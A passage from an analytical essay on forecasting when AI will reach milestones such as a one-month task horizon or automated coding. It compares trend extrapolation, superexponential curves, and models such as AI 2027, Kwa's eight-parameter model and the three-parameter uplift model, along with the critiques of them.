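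Horizons have since grown faster than even the simple trend in the forecast. If they keep growing at close to the present rate, models will reach a one-month horizon before OpenAI's compute growth slows. The slowdown could still delay later milestones, such as a one-year horizon.

### When will AI reach a one-month horizon?

METR uses one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone partly because new employees tend to become useful after about that long. In 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* projected that AI would reach this milestone in 2030 if the long trend continued, or in 2027 if the recent one did.

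The calculation now starts from about 40 hours on November 20, 2026. Getting from 40 hours to 167 takes about 2.06 doublings:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(167 ÷ 40)

The table also gives dates for a work year of 2,000 hours, which is 5.6 doublings away.

| Assumption | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: doubles every 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| Fast: doubles every 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
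| Damped: starts at the fast rate, and growth shrinks by 5% each month | September 2027 | never |
| Superexponential: starts at the fast rate, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | June 2027 | March 2028 |

The four assumptions give dates for the one-month horizon that fall within eight months of each other, because that horizon is only two doublings away. The results for the one-year horizon differ far more. The damped trend levels off at about 1,550 hours and never reaches one year, while the superexponential trend reaches an infinite horizon in November 2029.

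The damped forecast depends heavily on how strong the damping is. If growth shrinks by 10% a month instead of 5%, the one-month horizon arrives in April 2028, and at 15% it never arrives. Forecasters usually estimate the damping from the data, but growth in METR's data is speeding up, so they would probably find no damping. A forecaster who damps this trend needs a reason from outside the data, such as the expected slowdown in computing power.

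The choice of measurement can shift the forecast date more than the choice of curve. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the fast date would move by about four months and the slow date by about eight. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add roughly nine months to the fast date, if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5.

Measuring the horizon on real work instead of METR's tasks makes a bigger difference. Naam put the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks at about 16 minutes, after an adjustment. Reaching one month from there takes 9.3 doublings, which would happen by late 2029 at the fast rate and by spring 2032 at the slow one. Even these dates may be too early, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

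Tasks that depend on judgment don't yet have a usable trend to extend. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff rated the best AI-designed evaluations "borderline above the bar" in November 2026, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings.

### How extrapolation worked for other technologies

Many technologies get cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate, so researchers have been able to test what happens when forecasters extend such trends. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used cost data for 53 technologies. They pretended to stand at various points in the past, extended the trend from there and compared the result with what happened. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows in proportion to:

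τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future random shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. The two are equal when τ equals m. When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, misjudging the trend is the larger source of error.

This supports the guideline on long horizons better than the single study of medicine sales cited for it. But it supports keeping the trend as the central forecast and widening the range around it, as Farmer and Lafond did, whereas damping would lower the central forecast. Their test also somewhat favors extrapolation, because they included only technologies that had clearly improved.

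In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared trend models with expert judgment by checking past forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. Overall, the trend models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. But nearly all the forecasts, from both models and experts, underestimated progress.

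Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters underestimating growth. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly solar installations staying roughly level or growing slowly, while actual installations rose steeply. The agency says these scenarios describe what would happen under particular policies and aren't forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

Projections of solar costs had the same problem. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs fell by about 15% a year. Extending the earlier trend would have been more accurate than nearly all of these projections.

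Some exponential trends do stop, though. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and a Pentium 4 ran at about 3 gigahertz in 2002, roughly 600 times as fast. At that growth rate, clock speeds would have passed 1,800 gigahertz by 2026, but the fastest desktop chips run at about 6. Engineers had kept the heat under control by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower it enough, and faster chips became too hot. Damping the trend would have worked very well here.

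Computing kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising, because manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip and later built chips specialized for AI. Similarly, METR's measure of time horizons could level off while AI keeps improving in other ways. It could also keep rising while AI's performance on real work improves much less.

These cases support extending the trend with a wide range, unless the forecaster can name the cause that will stop it. Heat stopped the growth in clock speeds, for example, and some engineers saw the problem coming. A general feeling that growth can't go on is weaker evidence, because solar forecasters who relied on it would have been wrong in every year.

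A recent forecast of a plateau in AI has run into the same difficulty. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted METR's data with S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off, and forecast a plateau "in the near future". METR's measurements in November showed no sign of one. METR had already explained that such forecasts are fragile because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

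### Are time horizons growing superexponentially?

Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps getting shorter. A steepening curve isn't necessarily superexponential, because an ordinary exponential curve also gets steeper. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) adds that even increasing acceleration isn't enough unless the acceleration increases quickly relative to the curve itself.

Some superexponential curves reach infinity on a definite date. One example in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and reaches infinity in about 17 months. If 4.5 months instead means the time the first doubling takes, the curve reaches infinity after 19 months. The definition of "doubling time" alone therefore changes the date by more than two months.

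The AI Futures Project gives a reason to take the idea of an infinite time horizon seriously. It argues that people handle very long projects by dividing them into stages and learning new skills as needed, so an AI that had mastered these general skills could take on a project of any length. Going from one second to one day is about the same multiple as going from one year to 100,000 years, but the second step should need far fewer new skills. If so, doublings should get easier as horizons get longer.

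This argument is plausible, but we can't tell from it at what task length doublings start getting easier, or by how much. It also assumes that the remaining difficulty of long tasks is mostly a matter of general skills. But longer tasks may bring new problems, such as mistakes that nobody can detect for weeks.

The falling doubling times in METR's data fit the argument, but they also fit a single switch around 2024 from a slow exponential trend to a faster one. In December 2025, the AI Futures forecasters estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months. By their early 2026 update, Kokotajlo had cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. METR's original 2025 study found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one, which is a kind of superexponential curve. That comparison covered data only up to March 2025, so it missed most of the faster period.

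*AI 2027*'s superexponential curve was too steep in its first year. It projected 80% time horizons of about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, which a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025) called strong evidence against the curve. It was good evidence against that curve, but growth could still be superexponential if doubling times shrink more slowly.

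Part of the apparent acceleration might come from how METR measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons would therefore have grown quickly through this range without much improvement in the models.

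This can't explain the most recent growth, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time above that point. Horizons have kept doubling quickly in that range, which suggests the underlying improvement is real. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

AI's growing role in AI research is now the strongest reason to expect superexponential growth. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI sooner, doubling times should shrink. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has started. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated a twofold speedup, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

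However, faster progress doesn't have to keep accelerating, because the easy discoveries also run out sooner, as Cotra notes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

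On balance, superexponential growth deserves substantial weight. The curve alone wouldn't justify this, because the fast period contains only a few doublings and the measurements at the top are poor. Evidence from inside Anthropic also points to a cause for such growth, though it covers one company and about a year, and most of it isn't public. Under the Golden Rule, it isn't conservative to rule out superexponential growth or to treat it as certain.

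### Which date is the cautious one?

Predicting a late date isn't cautious for someone preparing for a danger. An engineer designs a flood wall to hold back a flood larger than the median one. A government that needs several years to prepare for AI that can automate research has the same reason to plan for it to arrive earlier than the median forecast.

Suppose being caught unprepared would cost a planner 20 times as much money as preparing. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 1 in 20, or 5%. In August 2026, Lifland forecast a 10% chance of fully automated coding before June 2027. The planner should therefore have started preparing for 2027, even while accepting the forecast's median of January 2030.

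For other decisions, the late date is the cautious one. A company that borrows to build data centers, and needs very capable AI in 2028 to repay the loan, should worry about AI arriving late. So should a school considering dropping its programming courses.

Because a wrong date harms people in such different ways, forecasters shouldn't move their dates earlier or later to be safe. A date shifted to suit governments misleads investors, and readers can't undo an adjustment they don't know about. It's better to publish an honest range and let each reader decide which end to plan for. The quality of the range then matters as much as the median, but the research behind the Golden Rule is least helpful on how to produce a good range.

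### Ratings for conservatism

These ratings use the Golden Rule's meaning of conservatism. A forecast rates well if it uses the relevant trends, adjusts them for known causes and gives a range that fits the evidence, and it earns no credit for predicting a late date.

| Forecast | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Biological Anchors* | Followed | Cotra extended long trends, let growth in spending and efficiency level off, and gave a wide range |
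| Full Takeoff Model | Partly followed | Davidson included causes of faster and slower growth, but had to estimate the strength of the feedback largely by judgment |
| *AI 2027* and its timelines forecast | Partly followed | The forecasters gave wide ranges, but put a lot of weight on superexponential growth when there was little data for it |
| AI Futures Model, up to August 2026 | Partly followed | The forecasters updated the trend as data came in, but Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because a single model impressed him |
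| November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues | Partly followed | They compared several extrapolations, but relied heavily on about a year of data from one company |
| Survey of AI researchers | Cannot be applied | The median answers don't show which trends the respondents used |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Cannot be applied | The combined forecasts don't show this either |
| Dates from company leaders | Cannot be applied | The leaders named years without a trend or a range that an auditor could check |
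| "AI as Normal Technology" | Partly followed | Narayanan and Kapoor used the history of how technologies spread, but gave no range of dates |

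## Do detailed models of AI progress forecast better than simple ones?

A forecaster needs only a starting point, a growth rate and a target to extend a trend. Several AI forecasters think this method leaves out too much. Computing power may grow more slowly, AI may speed up its own development, and an AI with a long time horizon may still be unable to replace a programmer. These forecasters have built models to account for these possibilities.

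Forecasting research generally supports simple methods, but it also supports decomposition (breaking a problem into parts), and a detailed model is one way to do that. None of the forecast milestones has been reached, so we can't score the models' main forecasts yet. We can still examine how each model arrives at its date, which inputs affect that date most, and how accurate the model was on the few short-range forecasts that have already resolved.

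### The *AI 2027* timelines forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder. The first, time-horizon extension, has six steps:

1. Start from the best model's 80% time horizon in March 2025, which was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central value was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
3. Choose a doubling time. Both used 4.5 months, which lies between the long-run trend and the faster recent one.
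4. Choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down.
5. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough.
6. Shorten the total because AI will speed up research along the way, and subtract about a month because companies have better models than they have released.

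A computer repeats these steps thousands of times, drawing most inputs from ranges. Some ranges are enormous, such as Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon, which ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Lifland's central values show how much the shape of the curve matters. Going from 15 minutes to 10 work years requires about 16.3 doublings, which take 73 months on the exponential curve but only 37 on the superexponential one, before any speedup from AI research. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027.

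Lifland gave more weight to the second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when an AI would match the best human on five of these tasks, given eight hours for each. They then listed what such an AI would still lack, estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress, and added up the months. They shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research.

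FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used the same structure with its own estimates. The table gives the median for each gap in months:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
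| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The method gave a median of 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, December 2028 with Lifland's and January 2032 with FutureSearch's, so the forecast depended mostly on the inputs. But the method helped the forecasters see where they disagreed. FutureSearch had the shortest estimate for the time-horizon gap, which had the most data behind it, and longer estimates for everything else.

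Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch said the biggest disagreement was over the gap for vague instructions and missing tests. RE-Bench lets AI agents check their scores at any time, and they did so about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real projects seldom allow this. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, researchers can hardly collect training examples or check an AI's results in much less time. Lifland expected an AI that had mastered long projects to have learned most of the necessary skills already. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI-designed evaluations weren't yet useful fits Schwarz's view somewhat better.

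Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate that the price of running a model falls about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected a tenfold fall. For "anything else", FutureSearch was mainly concerned that teams of AI agents would have trouble dividing up work and communicating.

### What an outside reader found in the code

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, any number of doublings will fit within a fixed period:

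longest possible time = first doubling time ÷ 0.1 = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The superexponential curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028, no matter where it starts. If the best AI in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a 10-year horizon would arrive more than 13 years later on the exponential curve but only eight months later on the superexponential one. When a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

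Lifland responded that the chance of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower that chance. That's reasonable, since nobody would expect doublings to get easier at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. But Lifland still put almost half of the probability on a curve for which AI's current ability hardly mattered.

METR's data couldn't settle the shape of the curve either. There were only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. Altogether the critique drew six curves that someone could defend, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' required horizons:

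| Curve | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-shaped, leveling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

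The first two have already failed, because the best models in November 2026 had a 50% horizon of about one work week, and their 80% horizon would be shorter. METR's long-run trend has so far been too slow.

The critique also found places where the write-up didn't match the code:

- Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. It used date ranges that each forecaster had chosen by judgment. These ranges did appear in a table, and titotal withdrew the word "falsehood" after noticing this, but still thought the write-up misleading.
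- The "exponential" version wasn't exponential, because the step for AI speeding up research made it accelerate.
- A widely shared graph of the forecast hadn't come from the model at all. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the code used 10%.

When titotal ran the speedup formula backward, it also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3% to 30%. The formula contained a bug that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed six months later. The intended formula can't give a speedup below 1, so its result when run backward would have matched Jurkovic's estimate. A simple check against the past had exposed a symptom of a nine-month error, but nobody had traced the cause.

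Lifland and Kokotajlo replied and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and that the write-up should have explained both the "exponential" case and the judgment behind the RE-Bench dates. They dropped one argument for superexponential growth and accepted that the RE-Bench step perhaps shouldn't be in the model. They hadn't had time to examine the criticism of the speedup formula in depth.

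Lifland and Kokotajlo still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said the updated model gave this more than a 10% chance even without superexponential growth built into the curve. They also defended including factors for which no good data exist, because leaving out an important factor is an assumption too. On at least one technical point, they had the better argument. titotal had cited a free fit to the RE-Bench scores, which leveled off at about 0.5, to show that such fits are unreliable. They pointed out that known solutions already score 1.0, so a forecaster has good reason to impose a higher ceiling.

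The critique shows that the 2027 date didn't come from the data alone. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

Lifland had revised both methods in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first method's forecast.

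### The AI Futures Model

The model that replaced this work is far larger. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who studied the larger model in detail, counts 33 parameters in it. A parameter here is a number that the forecaster has to supply.

The AI Futures Model tracks effective compute. As it rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and the company gets more coding done. Coding labor and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. What it learns from each experiment depends on research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and interpreting them. Multiplying experiments by research taste gives research effort, which improves the software:

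S′ = research effort × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it is growing, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, so AI can do more of the coding, which improves the software further. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level.

Choosing that level is the hard part. In the original version, forecasters first guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extended the relationship between time horizon and effective compute until it reached that horizon. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. Kwa reports that changing this parameter, with the other 32 held fixed, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

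Someone who rejects superexponential growth can set this parameter so that every doubling is equally hard. With Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025, this change moved the date five years later, to 2034. The AI Futures Project came to see "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, partly because it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

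Kwa wanted a model that people could understand more easily and that didn't depend on time horizons. It has two equations:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

In the first equation, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises. In the second equation, L is human labor, while α and ζ set how much extra labor and extra computing power help.

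The term L ÷ (1 − f) gives the speedup rule. Suppose 100 researchers divide their time equally among ten kinds of task, and AI takes over nine of them, doing them almost instantly. All 100 researchers can now work on the tenth, which gets ten times as much labor as before. In general:

speedup of research labor = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

| Share of tasks AI can do | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 |
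| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |

Automating 99% of tasks instead of 98% doubles the speedup of labor, because it halves the work left for people. But with α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold speedup of labor makes software improve only about 2.5 times as fast.

The AI Futures Model uses a slightly different rule, in which extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks instantly, this rule gives a speedup of about 32 instead of 10. The difference is smaller in actual runs, because AI in that model starts out only somewhat faster than people at the tasks it takes over.

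Kwa's median for AI doing more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, although the note says mid-2032 in one place. This milestone covers research as well as programming, so it differs from an Automated Coder. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

A short calculation comes close to this result. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. Going from 37.5% to 99% then takes about 2-million-fold growth. At the starting rates, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches the required level after 5.7 years, in September 2031. The full simulation adds AI's speedup of research, which brings the date forward, as well as slower growth in computing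 power after 2029 and harder software improvements, which push it back. Together, these additions shift the date by about a year.

Only β and the speed of automation (v) have a large effect on Kwa's date. Even raising β to 0.9, close to the top of its range, gives 2034. Kwa therefore suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

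That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Kwa estimated that AI could do at most half of AI research tasks at the start of 2026, so the upper half of the automation curve was an assumption. The remaining tasks could be much harder than the curve implies. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that a considered forecast should be less certain. A backtest wouldn't help much, because AI did very little AI research before 2025 and older data therefore contain almost none of the effect the model describes.

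### The three-parameter uplift model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a model that is simpler still. It takes coding uplift, subtracts 1 so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

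The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift is 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

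The required uplift matters least, since raising it from 10 to 32 delays the date by only nine months. The time needed is proportional to the doubling time. Present uplift matters most when it is close to 1, because 1.2 is five times as far above 1 as 1.04 is.

Changing all three inputs together gives a wider range of dates. With an uplift of 4 now, a 3.6-month doubling time and a required uplift of 20, the date is June 2027. With an uplift of 1.2 now, an eight-month doubling time and a required uplift of 32, it is June 2031.

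Evidence on the doubling time is weak. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the trend. The two surveys also aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought growth was slower.

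Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used AI models to estimate how long the code from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, an estimated 8% of the contributors' working days produced code that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year before. This suggests that uplift is growing. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built something different.

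A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic objection that speeding up a programmer, by however much, doesn't show that AI can work without one. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift is a fair measure of how much remains. Under Kwa's speedup rule, an uplift of 20 means AI can do 95% of the work and people must do the rest, while full automation would need an infinite uplift. A finite target such as 20 therefore makes sense only if AI can eventually do every task. The full AI Futures Model assumes this by letting its automation curve rise above 100%. That assumption may well be true, but the uplift data can't confirm it.

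### Adding up parts and multiplying probabilities

The best argument for a detailed model is that it breaks a forecast into parts, but this decomposition works best when forecasters know something about every part. AI forecasters know a lot about the growth of computing power but very little about how long an AI will take to learn to work without tests.

Adding up separate estimates lets some errors cancel. If Lifland's estimate for large codebases is too short and the estimate for cost is too long, the sum may still be about right. But leaving out a gap makes the forecast date too early, so all three sets of estimates include an allowance for "anything else".

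When forecasters multiply probabilities instead, each extra step can only lower the result. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in their 2023 essay "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". They wanted the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than $25 an hour. They estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

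| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots become widespread | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
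| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Almost none of the ten probabilities looks extreme, but their product does. Their geometric mean is about 58%. If it were 75%, the product would be 5.6%, or 14 times as high. So if a forecaster is somewhat too pessimistic at every step, the final estimate will be far too low.

This is especially likely because the steps depend on each other. If cheap AI could already learn faster than people, it could help design the robots, and investors would have an obvious reason to pay for chips and power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that their probabilities had to be conditional, but it's hard to fully imagine nine steps having succeeded when estimating the tenth. The list also describes only one route, and AI might reach the same outcome without one of the steps.

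The figure is low partly because the milestone is demanding and partly because it accounts for the risk of outside disruption, which the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out. But removing the last five steps raises the result only to 1.1%. A forecast can look rigorous because it has many parts, whether it predicts an early date or a late one.

A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* is also a chain of steps. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through events in detail is useful even if the particular story is unlikely. The exact sequence of events in *AI 2027* was always very improbable, but we can infer little from that about the chance of superintelligence by 2030, which could come about in many other ways.

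### How the models have done so far

The AI Futures Model predicted superhuman coders about five years later than the time-horizon method behind *AI 2027* when both used Lifland's central inputs and superexponential growth. About two of those years came from reducing how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Part of this reduction came from the bug fix, and the rest came from allowing for diminishing returns and assuming smaller speedups along the way. The forecasters said such improvements to the model had changed their views more than new data had.

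Those corrections were sensible, but the revised model then underestimated the quantity they had reduced. It had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November 2026, which is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. The more careful model did badly on the best test available, METR's assessment of Anthropic, though it isn't a clean test.

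Simple methods have sometimes failed too. Cotra's January 2026 forecast, a slightly adjusted trend line, looked much too slow within seven weeks. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three-parameter model gives a coding uplift of only about 2.5 for mid-November. That also seems low, given Cotra's estimate that AI would have to speed up researchers' labor four- to ninefold to double the pace of progress.

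After the miss, Lifland and colleagues compared several simple extrapolations with the full model. They forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
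| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 speedup | February 2027 |

Keeping only the matching runs is a legitimate way to update a model, but even with Kokotajlo's inputs, it discarded more than 96% of the runs. The remaining runs have unusual settings, and some may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

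The simple methods aren't necessarily better, since they use much of the same evidence and most leave out any further acceleration. But there's no sign so far that adding detail has made AI forecasts more accurate.

### What complexity buys and what it costs

Forecasters can use a detailed model to answer questions that a trend line can't. When titotal removed the research speedups from Lifland's original benchmarks-and-gaps model, its median forecast became four years later, so a reader who doubts that AI will speed up research much can see how that changes the forecast. Forecasters can also use the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of a government limit on computing power for AI development, while METR's time-horizon trend has no input for such a limit.

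Explicit assumptions are also easier to correct. Johnson and titotal could find faults in the *AI 2027* forecast because its inputs and code were public. Critics can't do the same with a company leader's statement that AGI will arrive in 2027, because it comes without a model to check.

The drawbacks of detailed models are harder to see. Each part of a model can contain a mistake, which can go unnoticed for months even when people are looking for it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project replaced an approximation that AI wasn't yet affecting the pace of progress. The approximation had once been harmless, but as AI began to help more, it would have made the forecast date for the Automated Coder too early. Forecasters with many uncertain inputs can also arrive at almost any date using only reasonable values.

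A complex model is also hard to learn from when it fails. After the November miss, Lifland and colleagues considered changing the model's parameters and structure, but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. If the three-parameter model misses, a forecaster has only three numbers and one curve to check.

The best practice is probably to publish a small model beside the large one and explain any difference between their dates. In August 2026, the small model gave Kokotajlo a date of May 2028, while his overall forecast, which relied mostly on the full model, was November 2027. The full model's extra detail moved the date by six months. Changing the doubling time from five months to eight would have moved it by more than twice as much, so better measurements of uplift would help the forecast more than adding another 30 parameters.

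### Ratings for model complexity

The first rating, for simplicity, measures whether people who use the forecast can understand how it works and whether its added parts are justified. The second, for decomposition, measures whether the forecaster split the problem into parts about which something is known.

| Forecast | Simplicity | Decomposition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biological Anchors* | Partly followed | Followed | Cotra used a few main quantities, but several competing estimates of the computing power needed |
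| Full Takeoff Model | Partly followed | Partly followed | Davidson's feedback loop has a clear purpose, but many of its inputs are hard to measure |
| *AI 2027* and its timelines forecast | Broken | Partly followed | The RE-Bench step added little, and several gaps had almost no data behind them |
| AI Futures Model, up to August 2026 | Partly followed | Partly followed | It has 33 parameters, but the forecasters later published a three-parameter version for comparison |
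| November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues | Followed | Partly followed | They set simple extrapolations beside the full model, but relied on uncertain estimates of research taste |
| Survey of AI researchers | Cannot be applied | Cannot be applied | The published medians don't come from a model |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Cannot be applied | Cannot be applied | The combined forecasts don't show how participants reached their answers |
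| Dates from company leaders | Cannot be applied | Cannot be applied | The leaders published no model |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Cannot be applied | Partly followed | Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention from adoption, but put no dates on either |

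## When AI forecasts agree, are they independent?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated in five ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, and every estimate fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is reassuring if the five calculations could have gone wrong in different ways, but if they all depend on the same few measurements, one faulty measurement could shift every date.

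### How much does averaging help?

Part of a forecaster's error is usually unique to them, such as a bad guess about how much ability a job requires. The rest is shared with other forecasters, such as expecting computing power to grow too slowly. Averaging forecasts shrinks the unique errors because they tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce the shared error.

Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate. Each has a standard error of s years, which is roughly the size of a typical miss, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Then:

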